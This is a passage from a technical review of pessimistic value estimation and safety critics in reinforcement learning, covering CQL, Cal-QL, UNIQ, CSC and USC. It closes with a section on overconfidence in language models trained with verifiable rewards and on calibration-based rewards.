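Suppose the operators had been in a hurry and had taken the wet floor on 95% of trips and the detour on only 5%. The dataset is large, so the critic's targets are correct, at 4 and 5. Kumar and colleagues prove that the best policy under CQL's values maximizes its estimated return minus $\omega$ times a measure of its distance from the data. If the robot takes the detour with probability $p$, it maximizes

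$$4 + p - \omega\,\frac{(p-0.05)^2}{0.05 \times 0.95}.$$

The best $p$ is $0.05 + 0.0475/(2\omega)$, so with $\omega = 1$ the robot takes the detour on 7.4% of trips. It crosses the wet floor on almost every trip and falls on about 9% of them, although the detour is clearly better in the data and never leads to a fall there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 to 10 as the usual range for a fixed weight. With $\omega = 10$, the robot takes the detour on 5.2% of trips.

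A penalty based on counts shrinks as the robot's data grow. With 100 trips and $k = 10$, the penalty on the five detours is large enough that the robot prefers the wet floor by 3.0 to 0.5. With 10,000 trips it prefers the detour by 4.6 to 3.9. Both penalties steer the robot away from cautious behaviour when it is rare in the data, but the count-based one stops doing so once there are enough examples of that behaviour.

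*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provides some evidence that this matters in practice. On datasets that mixed random and expert behaviour for two simulated robots, CQL's performance fell as the random share rose. Part of the decline may be due to having less expert data.

The critic can also make the reverse error and underestimate risk. With 20 recorded crossings of the wet floor, there is a 12% chance that none includes a fall. The critic would then value the wet floor at 10, and CQL would do little to lower that value because the action is well represented in the data. Pessimism corrects for actions missing from the data, but it does much less to correct for accidents missing from the data on common actions.

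A low value in a pessimistic critic can therefore mean that an action has led to bad outcomes or that nobody has tried it, and the value alone does not show which. An engineer who reads it as a danger rating will get false alarms about harmless but untried actions and no warning about familiar, dangerous ones whose accidents were not recorded. Safety critics that reverse the sign and raise the estimated probability of failure have the same ambiguity. Steier recommends estimating the data's coverage separately and, if coverage is poor, holding back the policy until there are more data.

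### Too much pessimism, and a floor on values

Critics of CQL object that it is often far more pessimistic than necessary. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that CQL penalizes some rarely observed states too heavily and that CQL's results on Walker2d depend strongly on the penalty's weight. The paper's proposed alternative learns from several steps of reward at a time and does well even with a small weight.

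Excessive pessimism can also make an agent behave recklessly once it starts to act. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) trained agents offline and then let them continue learning online. CQL's performance dropped at the start of the online phase, when its value estimates were far below the true returns, and recovered as the estimates rose to a realistic level.

Suppose CQL has pushed the detour's value down to −10 when its true value is 5. The robot goes online, tries the ramp and finds that it is worth 1. Because 1 is higher than −10, the robot switches from the detour to the ramp, even though the ramp is worse, until enough new trips correct the detour's value. A physical robot would therefore take its worst actions just after deployment.

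Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) prevents this with a floor. In the CQL loss, it replaces the first term with

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[\max\left(Q(s,a),\,V_D(s)\right)\right],$$

where $V_D(s)$ is the return that the behaviour in the data earns from that state. Once a value drops below the floor, the penalty stops pushing it down. In the original dataset, with 80 detours and 20 crossings of the wet floor, the floor is 4.8. The detour keeps a value near 5, and the discovery that the ramp is worth 1 does not tempt the robot. "Calibrated" has a narrow meaning here. It requires the policy's estimated value to be no lower than that of a reference policy, and it does not require predictions to match outcomes.

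Nakamoto and colleagues tested the method on 11 tasks involving mazes, robot arms and a robot hand. The table shows average scores out of 100 and regret, which is the average shortfall during online training on a scale from 0 (best) to 1.

| Method | Before online training | After | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| CQL, then soft actor-critic | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

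On a task where the hand turns a pen, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Cal-QL's floor on its value estimates helped most when the dataset was narrow. In a maze with varied data, CQL's values were already realistic, and the two methods performed about equally well.

But the floor weakens the protection against untried actions. Even if driving up the ramp would end in a wreck worth −20, nothing in Cal-QL pushes that action's value below 4.8. The ramp then ranks only just behind the detour, and a small error could put it first.

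Unrealistic values also do not seem to fully explain the early drop. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) trained agents offline with several methods, including Cal-QL, and then switched them to plain soft actor-critic. The older methods lost performance at the switch in several of the six tasks. In two tasks, the drop remained even when the dataset was large enough for learning an optimal policy. They often found a region of low-reward network weights between the weights before and after online training, and training apparently had to cross it. Their own method shapes how the critic's values change with the action, so that values rise towards actions in the data. Its performance did not drop at the switch in any of the six tasks.

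Some of the pessimism may be unnecessary if the network extrapolates less wildly. Che cites work by Nauman and colleagues suggesting that normalization and periodic resets of a network's weights can replace some regularization of the critic. Layer normalization rescales the signals inside a network, which limits how extreme its output can become on unfamiliar inputs. Nakamoto and colleagues compared Cal-QL with RLPD, a method that combines layer normalization with several critics and uses the offline data during online training, with no CQL penalty. When both methods used RLPD's network design and made 20 updates per step, Cal-QL generally ended at a similar or higher level and had less regret along the way. So normalization and multiple critics could provide much of the penalty's benefit once new data were arriving, but starting from a pessimistic policy still helped the agent avoid some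 bad episodes.

### Adjusting pessimism to the data

A single weight applies the same pessimism to a state that appears thousands of times in the data and to one that appears twice. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) varies the pessimism from state to state. It builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids valuing untried actions during training by learning each state's value from recorded actions alone. A setting $\tau$ determines whether that value is closer to the average value of those actions ($\tau = 0.5$) or to the value of the best one ($\tau$ near 1).

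UNIQ trains several value networks and measures their disagreement $\sigma(s)$. It also sets aside part of the dataset and calculates how far each value there is from its one-step target. A high quantile of these errors, $\hat q$, becomes the yardstick, and the uncertainty of a state is

$$u(s) = \frac{\sigma(s)}{\hat q}.$$

UNIQ lowers $\tau$ where $u$ is above 1, which makes it more cautious, and raises $\tau$ where $u$ is below 1. UNIQ borrows this from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set error margins that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate. That guarantee does not apply to individual states. Upadhyay says that $\hat q$ only puts disagreement on a comparable scale across tasks.

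Measuring disagreement against one-step errors can also make the agent less cautious in tasks with unpredictable accidents. These errors include ordinary randomness in outcomes, so $\hat q$ can be large in such tasks, and the same disagreement then counts as less uncertainty.

UNIQ also subtracts $\kappa\sigma(s)$ from the values in its training targets, and its tests are good evidence against a uniform penalty. With $\kappa = 1$ everywhere, it scored 77.4 on a Walker2d dataset but only 13.7 on a Hopper dataset, where removing the penalty raised the score to 58.1. The evidence for the full adaptive method is weaker. It averaged 59.4 over four tasks, compared with 57.7 for $\kappa = 0$ throughout, but Upadhyay chose $\kappa$ separately for each task and used only one run per task.

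### CQL against its successors

Upadhyay also lists average scores on nine datasets for three simulated robots, taking the figures for other methods from earlier reports.

| Method | Form of pessimism | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | Lowers the values of unsupported actions | 78.3 |
| IQL | Learns only from recorded actions | 81.6 |
| SAC-N | Takes the lowest of many critics | 83.5 |
| UNIQ | Varies caution by state | 85.2 |
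| ReBRAC | Keeps the policy close to the data | 89.7 |
| EDAC | Uses many critics trained to differ | 92.9 |

CQL now scores below most of the methods that followed it. The gap is largest on one Hopper dataset, where CQL scored 59.1 and ReBRAC scored 102.3. On a HalfCheetah dataset that included expert data, CQL scored slightly higher than IQL. The strong results for SAC-N and EDAC also qualify the 2020 finding that taking the lowest estimate from 20 critics was useless. Researchers have since used disagreement between critics successfully, with sets of 10 to 50 critics and, in EDAC, training that keeps the critics from all making the same error.

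UNIQ's place in the table is uncertain because its figures appear to be the best scores reached during training. They average 77.9 on the four tasks used to test $\kappa$, compared with 59.4 in those tests.

These rankings are also based on average return. They do not include the comparison of predicted and actual values that Kumar and colleagues made in 2020, so a method near the top could still badly misestimate the values of the actions it avoids.

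## Safety critics trained to overestimate risk

Suppose the delivery robot has taken an unfamiliar route five times without a crash. The observed crash rate is 0, but the route could still be dangerous. If one trip in five ends in a crash, a robot will make five safe trips in a row about a third of the time, since $0.8^5 = 0.33$. A more careful estimate is the highest crash risk that five safe trips leave plausible. At 95% confidence, this upper bound solves $(1-p)^5 = 0.05$:

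$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45.$$

A robot that acts on a risk of 45% instead of 0 will avoid the dangerous route, or take it only for a high reward. It will treat a route that never causes a crash the same way, because five safe trips give that route the same upper bound. The bound falls below 5% only after 59 safe trips.

A robot with a camera cannot count its visits, so it cannot calculate a bound that depends on those counts. CAL uses the disagreement between several critics instead. Another approach reverses the sign of the CQL penalty to raise the estimated risk of actions the data do not support.

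### The CQL penalty in reverse

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, applied the reversed penalty to an agent that is still exploring. Their method, CSC, needs only a signal that is 1 when a catastrophic failure ends the episode and 0 otherwise. The critic $Q_c$ estimates the probability of failure by minimizing

$$\omega\left(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right]\right) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\left(Q_c(s,a)-y\right)^2\right],$$

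where $D$ is now the agent's stored experience and $y$ is again the Bellman target. The first two terms have the opposite signs from CQL's, so they raise the estimated risk of actions the current policy prefers and lower that of actions in the data. For an action that occurs in the data, the minimum is at

$$Q_c(s,a) = y + \omega\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_D(a|s)} - 1\right).$$

The estimate is too high for actions the policy takes more often than they appear in the data, and too low for actions it takes less often. Suppose one wet-floor crossing in ten ends in a fall, the detour is always safe, and 20% of the stored trips are crossings. The table shows the result for $\omega = 0.5$, the weight used in the experiments, assuming the targets are correct and the critic minimizes the loss exactly.

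| Policy's share of crossings | Wet floor (true risk 0.10) | Detour (true risk 0) | Policy's average risk, estimated | Policy's average risk, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | −0.19 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10% | −0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The critic never underestimates the policy's average risk. But in the last row, where the robot acts more carefully than it did in its stored experience, the critic rates the wet floor as safer than the detour. A neural network would make these figures less exact, and a smaller penalty weight would shrink the error. The penalty guarantees a cautious estimate only for the policy as a whole, just as CQL's lower bound applies to a policy's value and not to the value of each action.

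### Rejecting actions above a threshold

CSC also uses the critic to check each action before the agent takes it. The policy proposes an action at random, and the agent rejects it if the estimated risk exceeds

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\left(d - \hat F_{\text{old}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the limit on the probability of failure per episode and $\hat F_{\text{old}}$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. The agent draws up to 100 candidates. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues set a maximum number of draws because a critic that greatly overestimates risk might reject every action, and the agent would then never move.

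The threshold is very strict. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 0.03 and no failures in the previous round, the threshold is 0.0003. If the previous failure rate was above the limit, the threshold is negative and no valid probability can pass. In such rounds the agent takes the candidate that looks safest, so only the order of the estimates matters.

Choosing the action with the lowest of many risk estimates also brings back the bias that makes the chosen action look too safe. If the errors on 100 equally risky candidates were independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate would be about 2.5 standard deviations too low on average. The same policy proposes all the candidates and the same critic estimates their risk, so the errors are probably similar and the bias smaller. Still, part of the critic's deliberate overestimate only offsets the bias this choice creates.

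### What the bound on failures contains

The main theorem limits the failure probability $F_{\text{new}}$ of the policy after each update. With high probability,

$$F_{\text{new}} \le d + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The term $\zeta$ allows for error in measuring the old policy's failure rate and shrinks as the agent collects more episodes. The term $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage, which is the extra risk of an action compared with the policy's usual behaviour. $\Delta$ has a minus sign because a more pessimistic critic permits fewer policies. The last term accounts for the change in the policy and is the same as in the guarantee for MICE, where $A_{\max}$ is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state.

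The experiments used the same settings as MICE, so the last term is again about $1{,}400\,A_{\max}$, and an $A_{\max}$ of 0.001 adds 1.4 to a bound on a probability. A large enough $\Delta$ would cancel this term, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues can assume only that $A_{\max}$ is at most 2, so $\Delta$ would have to exceed 28 to guarantee this. They cap the critic's estimates at 1, so it cannot overestimate by that much. If the data came from the previous policy alone, the penalty would produce a $\Delta$ of about 0.01.

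The proof also assumes that every action passes the filter. The paper acknowledges that the cap of 100 draws breaks this assumption early in training. Another theorem states that total failures grow only with the square root of the number of training steps if the designer tightens the limit over time. Its proof drops the last two terms of the bound, which is valid only if the overestimate outweighs the effect of the policy's change. The theorems show how overestimation could help, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

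### Five simulated tasks

In two of the five 2020 tasks, a point-shaped robot and a car had to reach a goal without spending too long in traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block across a table without toppling it or, in the other task, without letting it leave a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting from a policy that could already stand. Bharadhwaj and colleagues ran each method with four random seeds.

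CSC had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe-exploration methods, and its rewards were similar to or better than those of an agent trained without constraints. CPO and a method with an ensemble of 20 safety critics also reached nearly zero failures by the end of training. CSC got there much sooner, so its main advantage was fewer accidents during training.

A stricter limit reduced failures further but slowed the growth in reward. Even with the limit at zero, the agent still failed quite a few times. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute these failures to the critic's errors early in training, and note that an agent whose only safety information is a failure signal has to fail a few times to learn what is unsafe. In the car task, giving the critic 1,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe before training substantially reduced failures.

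Performance was almost the same with penalty weights of 0.05, 0.5 and 5. This is surprising if the size of the overestimate is what prevents accidents. The filter may have prevented many of them by ranking candidate actions by estimated risk, since the ranking does not depend on the overall level of the estimates. The published comparisons did not include CSC with the filter but without the penalty, which would have separated the two effects.

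### The price of uniform caution

Small overestimates accumulate through bootstrapping. If the penalty raises the average estimate by 0.01 in each state, the total overestimate rises towards $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$, the highest value a probability can have. The critic then rates nearly everything as dangerous, so it gives little information about where the danger is.

An agent trained on such a critic can become *less* careful. Suppose steering left lowers a car's crash risk from 0.30 to 0.10 but costs 1 in reward. With a Lagrange multiplier of 10, the reduction in risk is worth 2, so the policy steers left. If the critic adds 0.2 to both risks, nothing changes. But if it puts them at 1.00 and 0.95, the reduction appears to be worth only 0.5, and the policy goes straight on. The critic has overestimated both risks, and the car has taken the more dangerous option. (The multiplier may later rise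 to compensate, but then it also rises for hazards the critic rates correctly.)

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that conservative safety critics often flatten the estimated cost by overestimating it. The policy learns from the slope of the estimate, so a flat estimate gives it little or no signal. In places that are already safe, an inflated cost can also outweigh the reward and stall learning, and like other pessimistic errors, the overestimate can persist.

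The effect was measured in CarGoal2, a simulated task in which a car must reach a goal among twenty hazards, by comparing each critic's map of estimated cost with the true map. The mean squared error in the slope was 1.95 for CSC and 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic. CSC was more accurate on the contrast between safe and unsafe places, with an error of 0.04 compared with 0.09 for the ordinary critic.

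### Caution in proportion to uncertainty

The Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), proposed in the same paper, aims to overestimate cost only where the critic is uncertain or the predicted cost is high. It predicts total future cost instead of a probability of failure. For each stored action in a training batch, it calculates

$$u(s,a) = g^\top\left(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \delta I\right)^{-1} g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to the network's weights, the sum runs over the batch, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant. The score is high when few other examples in the batch constrain the weights that determine this estimate. If the critic were a table, $u$ would be almost exactly $1/n$ for an action that appears $n$ times in the batch, so the score is a count-based measure adapted to networks.

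USC multiplies the conservative part of the loss by $\log(1+u)$ and doubles this weight if the predicted cost is above the batch average. Since $u$ cannot exceed 1 for an action in the batch, the weight is between 0 and 1.39.

The printed equation for the conservative part does not match its description. Leaving out the rescaling of the estimates, and with the weight applied to both terms as in the paper's appendix, the critic minimizes its usual squared error plus

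$$\tfrac12\,\tilde u(s,a)\left[\log\sum_{a'} e^{Q_c(s,a')} - Q_c(s,a)\right],$$

where $\tilde u$ is the weight, $a$ is the stored action and the $a'$ are actions drawn at random. Minimizing this expression *lowers* the estimated cost of the random actions, most strongly the costliest ones, and raises that of the stored action. This is the original CQL penalty, which is pessimistic for rewards but optimistic about the cost of untried actions. According to the text, however, the loss is higher when the random alternatives look safer than the stored action, which would require the opposite sign. The appendix proves that random sampling makes the penalty larger and treats a larger penalty as more conservative, but it keeps the sign in the equation. The paper therefore leaves open which sign the experiments used.

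USC also has a refinement step that moves the estimates for the most uncertain examples in the batch towards a weighted average of the costs recorded for similar examples, while limiting how far the critic may change. As printed, this average uses single-step costs, although the critic predicts a total over many steps. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.95, a constant cost of 1 per step gives a discounted total of 20, so a target of 1 would pull the estimate down sharply.

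### The results for USC

Bethell and colleagues tested the methods on four driving tasks, a robot arm reaching for a target (FetchReach) and a running robot with a speed limit (HalfCheetah). All methods used DDPG as the underlying agent, with five runs each. The table gives average cost and then average reward per episode during training.

| Task | Cost limit | No safety critic | Ordinary critic | CSC | USC |
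|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 1.05 / 6.57 | 1.02 / 6.60 | 1.03 / 6.56 | 0.96 / 6.55 |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 5.36 / 8.74 | 5.65 / 7.54 | 5.28 / 8.65 | 5.05 / 8.84 |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 9.50 / 6.20 | 5.96 / 5.12 | 5.57 / 5.48 | 6.01 / 6.38 |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 10.30 / 7.51 | 4.04 / 2.48 | 6.49 / 6.45 | 6.32 / 7.69 |
| FetchReach | 5 | 8.19 / −4.36 | 3.18 / 1.98 | 3.91 / −1.53 | 3.20 / 3.92 |
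| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 21.82 / 5.71 | 0.32 / 3.19 | 2.71 / 4.13 | 0.20 / 3.76 |

The paper's headline figure is a reduction in safety violations of about 40%. Bethell and colleagues specify in their conference abstract that this refers to cost in CarButton1, which fell from 9.50 with no safety critic to 6.01 with USC, or by 37%. CSC had an even lower cost in that task but earned less reward. In the other five tasks, USC's cost was lower than CSC's, by 3% to 7% in three of them and by more in FetchReach and HalfCheetah. USC still exceeded the cost limit in four of the six tasks.

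The other headline figure, a reduction of about 83% in the error of the cost gradient, comes from CarGoal2, where the error was 0.10 with USC and 0.58 with the ordinary critic. CSC's error was 1.95, so USC's was 95% lower. Despite the more accurate gradient, USC's cost in that task was only slightly lower than CSC's, at 5.05 compared with 5.28.

Both advantages over CSC may owe more to the refinement step than to the uncertainty-weighted penalty. When Bethell and colleagues removed refinement, costs rose in all six tasks and exceeded CSC's in the four driving tasks. A penalty that lowers the cost of untried actions could have this effect, but so could one that is simply less cautious than CSC's. Refinement also cut the reward in HalfCheetah from 6.64 to 3.76.

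In ten test episodes after training, USC's average cost in CarGoal2 was 20.2, four times the limit. CSC averaged 27.0 and the ordinary critic 31.2. In CarButton1, USC averaged 15.9 and CSC 7.9. These averages are rough because costs varied widely between episodes, but they give little reason to expect any of these critics to keep an agent within its limit in the harder driving tasks.

The same experiments also test deliberate overestimation, because the ordinary critic and CSC worked with the same agent. CSC had a clearly lower cost in only two of the six tasks and a clearly higher one in three. In CarButton2, the ordinary critic's cost stayed low partly because the agent stopped completing the task. In HalfCheetah, however, CSC had more than eight times the ordinary critic's cost, for a moderately higher reward. Bethell and colleagues' maps show inflated cost estimates for CSC, so it does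 seem to have overestimated as intended.

A safety critic clearly helped in the harder tasks. Compared with the agent that had none, CSC reduced cost by 41% in CarButton1, 37% in CarButton2 and 88% in HalfCheetah, but earned 12%, 14% and 28% less reward. The evidence that overestimation adds to this benefit is mixed. It is stronger for a margin based on disagreement, since removing that margin from CAL led to significantly more violations.

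### Unfamiliar actions in fixed datasets

An agent learning offline cannot test whether an unfamiliar action is safe, so the case for overestimating the action's cost is stronger. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* does this by generating examples of actions the agent should avoid. It labels a recorded action as unsafe if a violation follows soon afterwards, which means within 13 steps under its settings and a cost of 1 per violation. A generative model trained on the dataset then produces new state-action pairs, and a classifier selects those that resemble the unsafe examples. The method also uses the model to generate pairs outside the range of the data, and treats a pair as unfamiliar if the model reconstructs it much less accurately than real data.

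The cost critic fits its Bellman targets subject to the condition

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe or unfamiliar}}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right] \ge c_{\min},$$

where $c_{\min}$ is a cost the designer chooses. A Lagrange multiplier raises the estimates until they meet this condition. The pressure then eases, whereas CSC's penalty keeps pushing as long as the policy differs from the data. A second condition lowers the estimated reward of the same actions, in case a high reward would otherwise outweigh the cost.

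The condition applies to the average estimate, so it does not protect against every dangerous action. If $c_{\min}$ is 10, estimates of 18 and 2 satisfy it, even though 2 is below the minimum. The paper proves that a large enough multiplier would raise the estimated cost of every generated action above $c_{\min}$, but calculating that multiplier requires knowing the true costs. The paper reports competitive rewards and better safety than earlier methods on DSRL, a standard collection of offline safety tasks.

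Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, rely mainly on keeping the agent away from unfamiliar actions. They train a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into actions like those in the data, and penalize the policy for departing from it. They also estimate cost pessimistically, using an upper bound across several critics much like CAL's. When improving reward would worsen cost, they remove the conflicting part of each gradient before combining the two.

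Staying close to the data limits how much worse the learned policy can be than the people or programs that produced the data. Guo and colleagues prove that its total cost is at most

$$J_c(\pi_D) + \frac{(c_{\max} + \gamma A_D)\sqrt{2\kappa}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $J_c(\pi_D)$ is the cost of the behaviour in the data, $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step, $\kappa$ limits the KL divergence between the two policies, and $A_D$ is the largest average cost advantage of the recorded behaviour over the learned policy. They interpret this as a guarantee that the learned policy is at least as safe as the recorded behaviour, but the inequality allows it to be worse. With $c_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $A_D = 0$ and a small divergence of 0.01, it allows an extra cost of about 1,400, when no policy can incur more than 100.

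Guo and colleagues report that their method consistently met its cost limits on the DSRL tasks with the same settings throughout. If the recorded behaviour is itself dangerous, though, a policy kept close to it will also be dangerous unless the method's cost critic steers it away.

### Reading a raised estimate as a probability

The 45% bound on the robot's unfamiliar route is far above the most likely crash risk, but whatever the true risk is, a bound calculated this way will fall below it in at most 5% of samples. An engineer can test this by calculating the bound for many routes with known crash rates.

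CSC's estimates have no such error rate. In the wet-floor example, the estimated risk ranged from −0.15 to 0.85 as the policy changed, although the true risk was always 0.10. The size of the shift depends on the penalty's weight and on how far the policy has moved from its stored experience, and bootstrapping enlarges it. A threshold such as 0.1 therefore doesn't correspond to one failure in ten, and the failure rate it allows can change during training. The offline method with generated examples has a related problem, because it pushes its estimates for known hazards and merely unfamiliar actions towards the same minimum.

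Designers who need both a cautious agent and a risk estimate that people can read as a probability could train a second critic on the same experience without the penalty. The agent would act on the first critic's raised estimate, while people would read the second critic's. The second critic could still underestimate risk, especially if the data contain few accidents, and designers could measure the error only by comparing its estimates with actual failures.

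## Overconfidence in language models trained by reinforcement learning

An overconfident language model underestimates the risk that its answers are wrong. It might claim to be 95% sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time. Developers now train many models with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and the model receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. This training makes models more accurate but often leaves them overconfident. The causes are mostly different from those that inflate a critic's estimates.

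### Three measures of confidence

The most direct measure of a language model's confidence is the probability it gives in its answer. A second measure uses the probabilities of the tokens, the small pieces of text that the model draws one at a time to write its answer. An answer made of high-probability tokens counts as confident. Developers can also train a separate critic, often a second language model, to predict whether an answer is right.

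Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared all three on one open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it with RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to make many answers uncertain. The trained model got 63% right.

The table gives two scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, so 0 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

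| Measure of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Separate critic | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

The model answered 63% of the questions correctly, but these scores imply that it stated a probability of nearly 100% on nearly every question, which made the stated probabilities useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The token probabilities were about as inflated but ranked the answers better. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the tokens of the final answer are almost certain by the time it writes them. The critic was close to calibrated on HotpotQA, but its calibration error more than tripled on the other datasets.

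### What training for correctness changed

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked token probabilities during training. They used GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that has no critic. For each question the model generates a group of answers, here eight, and each answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely. The model, Qwen3-8B, was trained on mathematics problems for about 120 steps and tested on AIME24, a set of competition problems, with eight attempts at each.

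Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The paper's measure of overconfidence, which counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (The text gives these figures for AIME24, but the results table lists them as averages over five benchmarks, with 0.431 and 0.505 for AIME24 alone.)

Ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) on AIME24 fell from 0.461 to 0.370 as accuracy rose from 27.5% to 42.5%. The overconfidence measure was 0.505 after training, even though the printed definition makes it one part of ECE, so it cannot be larger than ECE. Ma and colleagues may have averaged over only the overconfident answers. Their formula for confidence is also puzzling, because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. A thousand tokens at 0.99 each would give 0.00004, so a figure of 0.88 is more likely an average per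 token. That average would measure how predictable the text is, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is right.

The results for stated confidence are also mixed. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematical and eight general benchmarks. The table compares the ECE of stated confidence before and after training for correctness alone.

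| Experiment | Trained subject, before | Trained subject, after | Other subjects, before | Other subjects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.37 | – | – |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy narrowed in the subject it was trained on and widened in others. In the HotpotQA experiment, judging by the figures, average confidence rose from about 93% to nearly 100% on all the datasets. The gap narrowed on HotpotQA because accuracy rose more, from 40% to 63%. It widened on the other datasets because accuracy stayed near 54%.

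### A reward that ignores confidence

If a model is rewarded only for correctness, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The model therefore does best by always guessing. It earns the same reward whether it says it is 10% or 100% confident, so the reward neither pushes stated confidence up nor stops it from drifting up.

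This overconfidence differs from maximization bias because the checker scores each answer correctly and GRPO has no critic whose estimates could be inflated, so taking the lower of two critics' estimates, as TD3 does, would not fix it. Maximization bias can still arise later if a user samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest stated confidence. In tests by Damani and colleagues, a majority vote weighted by confidence was more accurate than keeping the most confident answer.

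Training raises token probabilities more directly, by making the tokens of rewarded answers more likely. This reward doesn't require a policy to put all its probability on a single response, although Ma and colleagues argue that the best policy must do so. If two solutions are both correct, a policy that uses each half the time earns as much as one that always uses the same solution. The concentration must therefore come from the way training proceeds.

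GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can cause overconfidence even when the reward favours accurate probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of random events, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and a group contains two predictions, 70% and 90%. The 70% prediction's reward is 0.15 higher on average, because the 90% prediction gets a much lower reward when the event doesn't occur. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation gives the prediction with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large the difference. The 90% prediction has the higher reward 70% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.4, and training makes it more likely.

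On synthetic data, training with GRPO led to predictions of 1%, the lowest value allowed, for every event with a true probability below one half. An accident that happens three times in ten would be rated at 1%. When Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO to predict the results of gene experiments, its expected calibration error was 0.292. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the error was 0.036, and two other algorithms did about as well. Accuracy was almost the same throughout, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence.

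### Making honesty pay

Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and change the reward to

$$R = z - (q - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, long used to grade weather forecasts. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward is

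$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals the probability $p$ that its answer is correct. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, stating 90% earns 0.27 and stating 100% earns 0.20. A model that states $q = p$ earns $p^2$ on average, which increases with $p$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 30% chance of being right can earn at most 0.09 on average.

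On HotpotQA, RLCR cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 62.1%. In a separate run on mathematics, it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10. On the six other datasets, the HotpotQA model's error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large enough to mislead a user. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the ordinary RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number lowered its error on HotpotQA only to 0.34.

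*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain in medical diagnosis, where the error for the model's top answer was 0.34 with RLVR and 0.02 with RLCR. On programming tasks, however, RLCR barely helped, with an error of 0.53 compared with 0.56 for RLVR.

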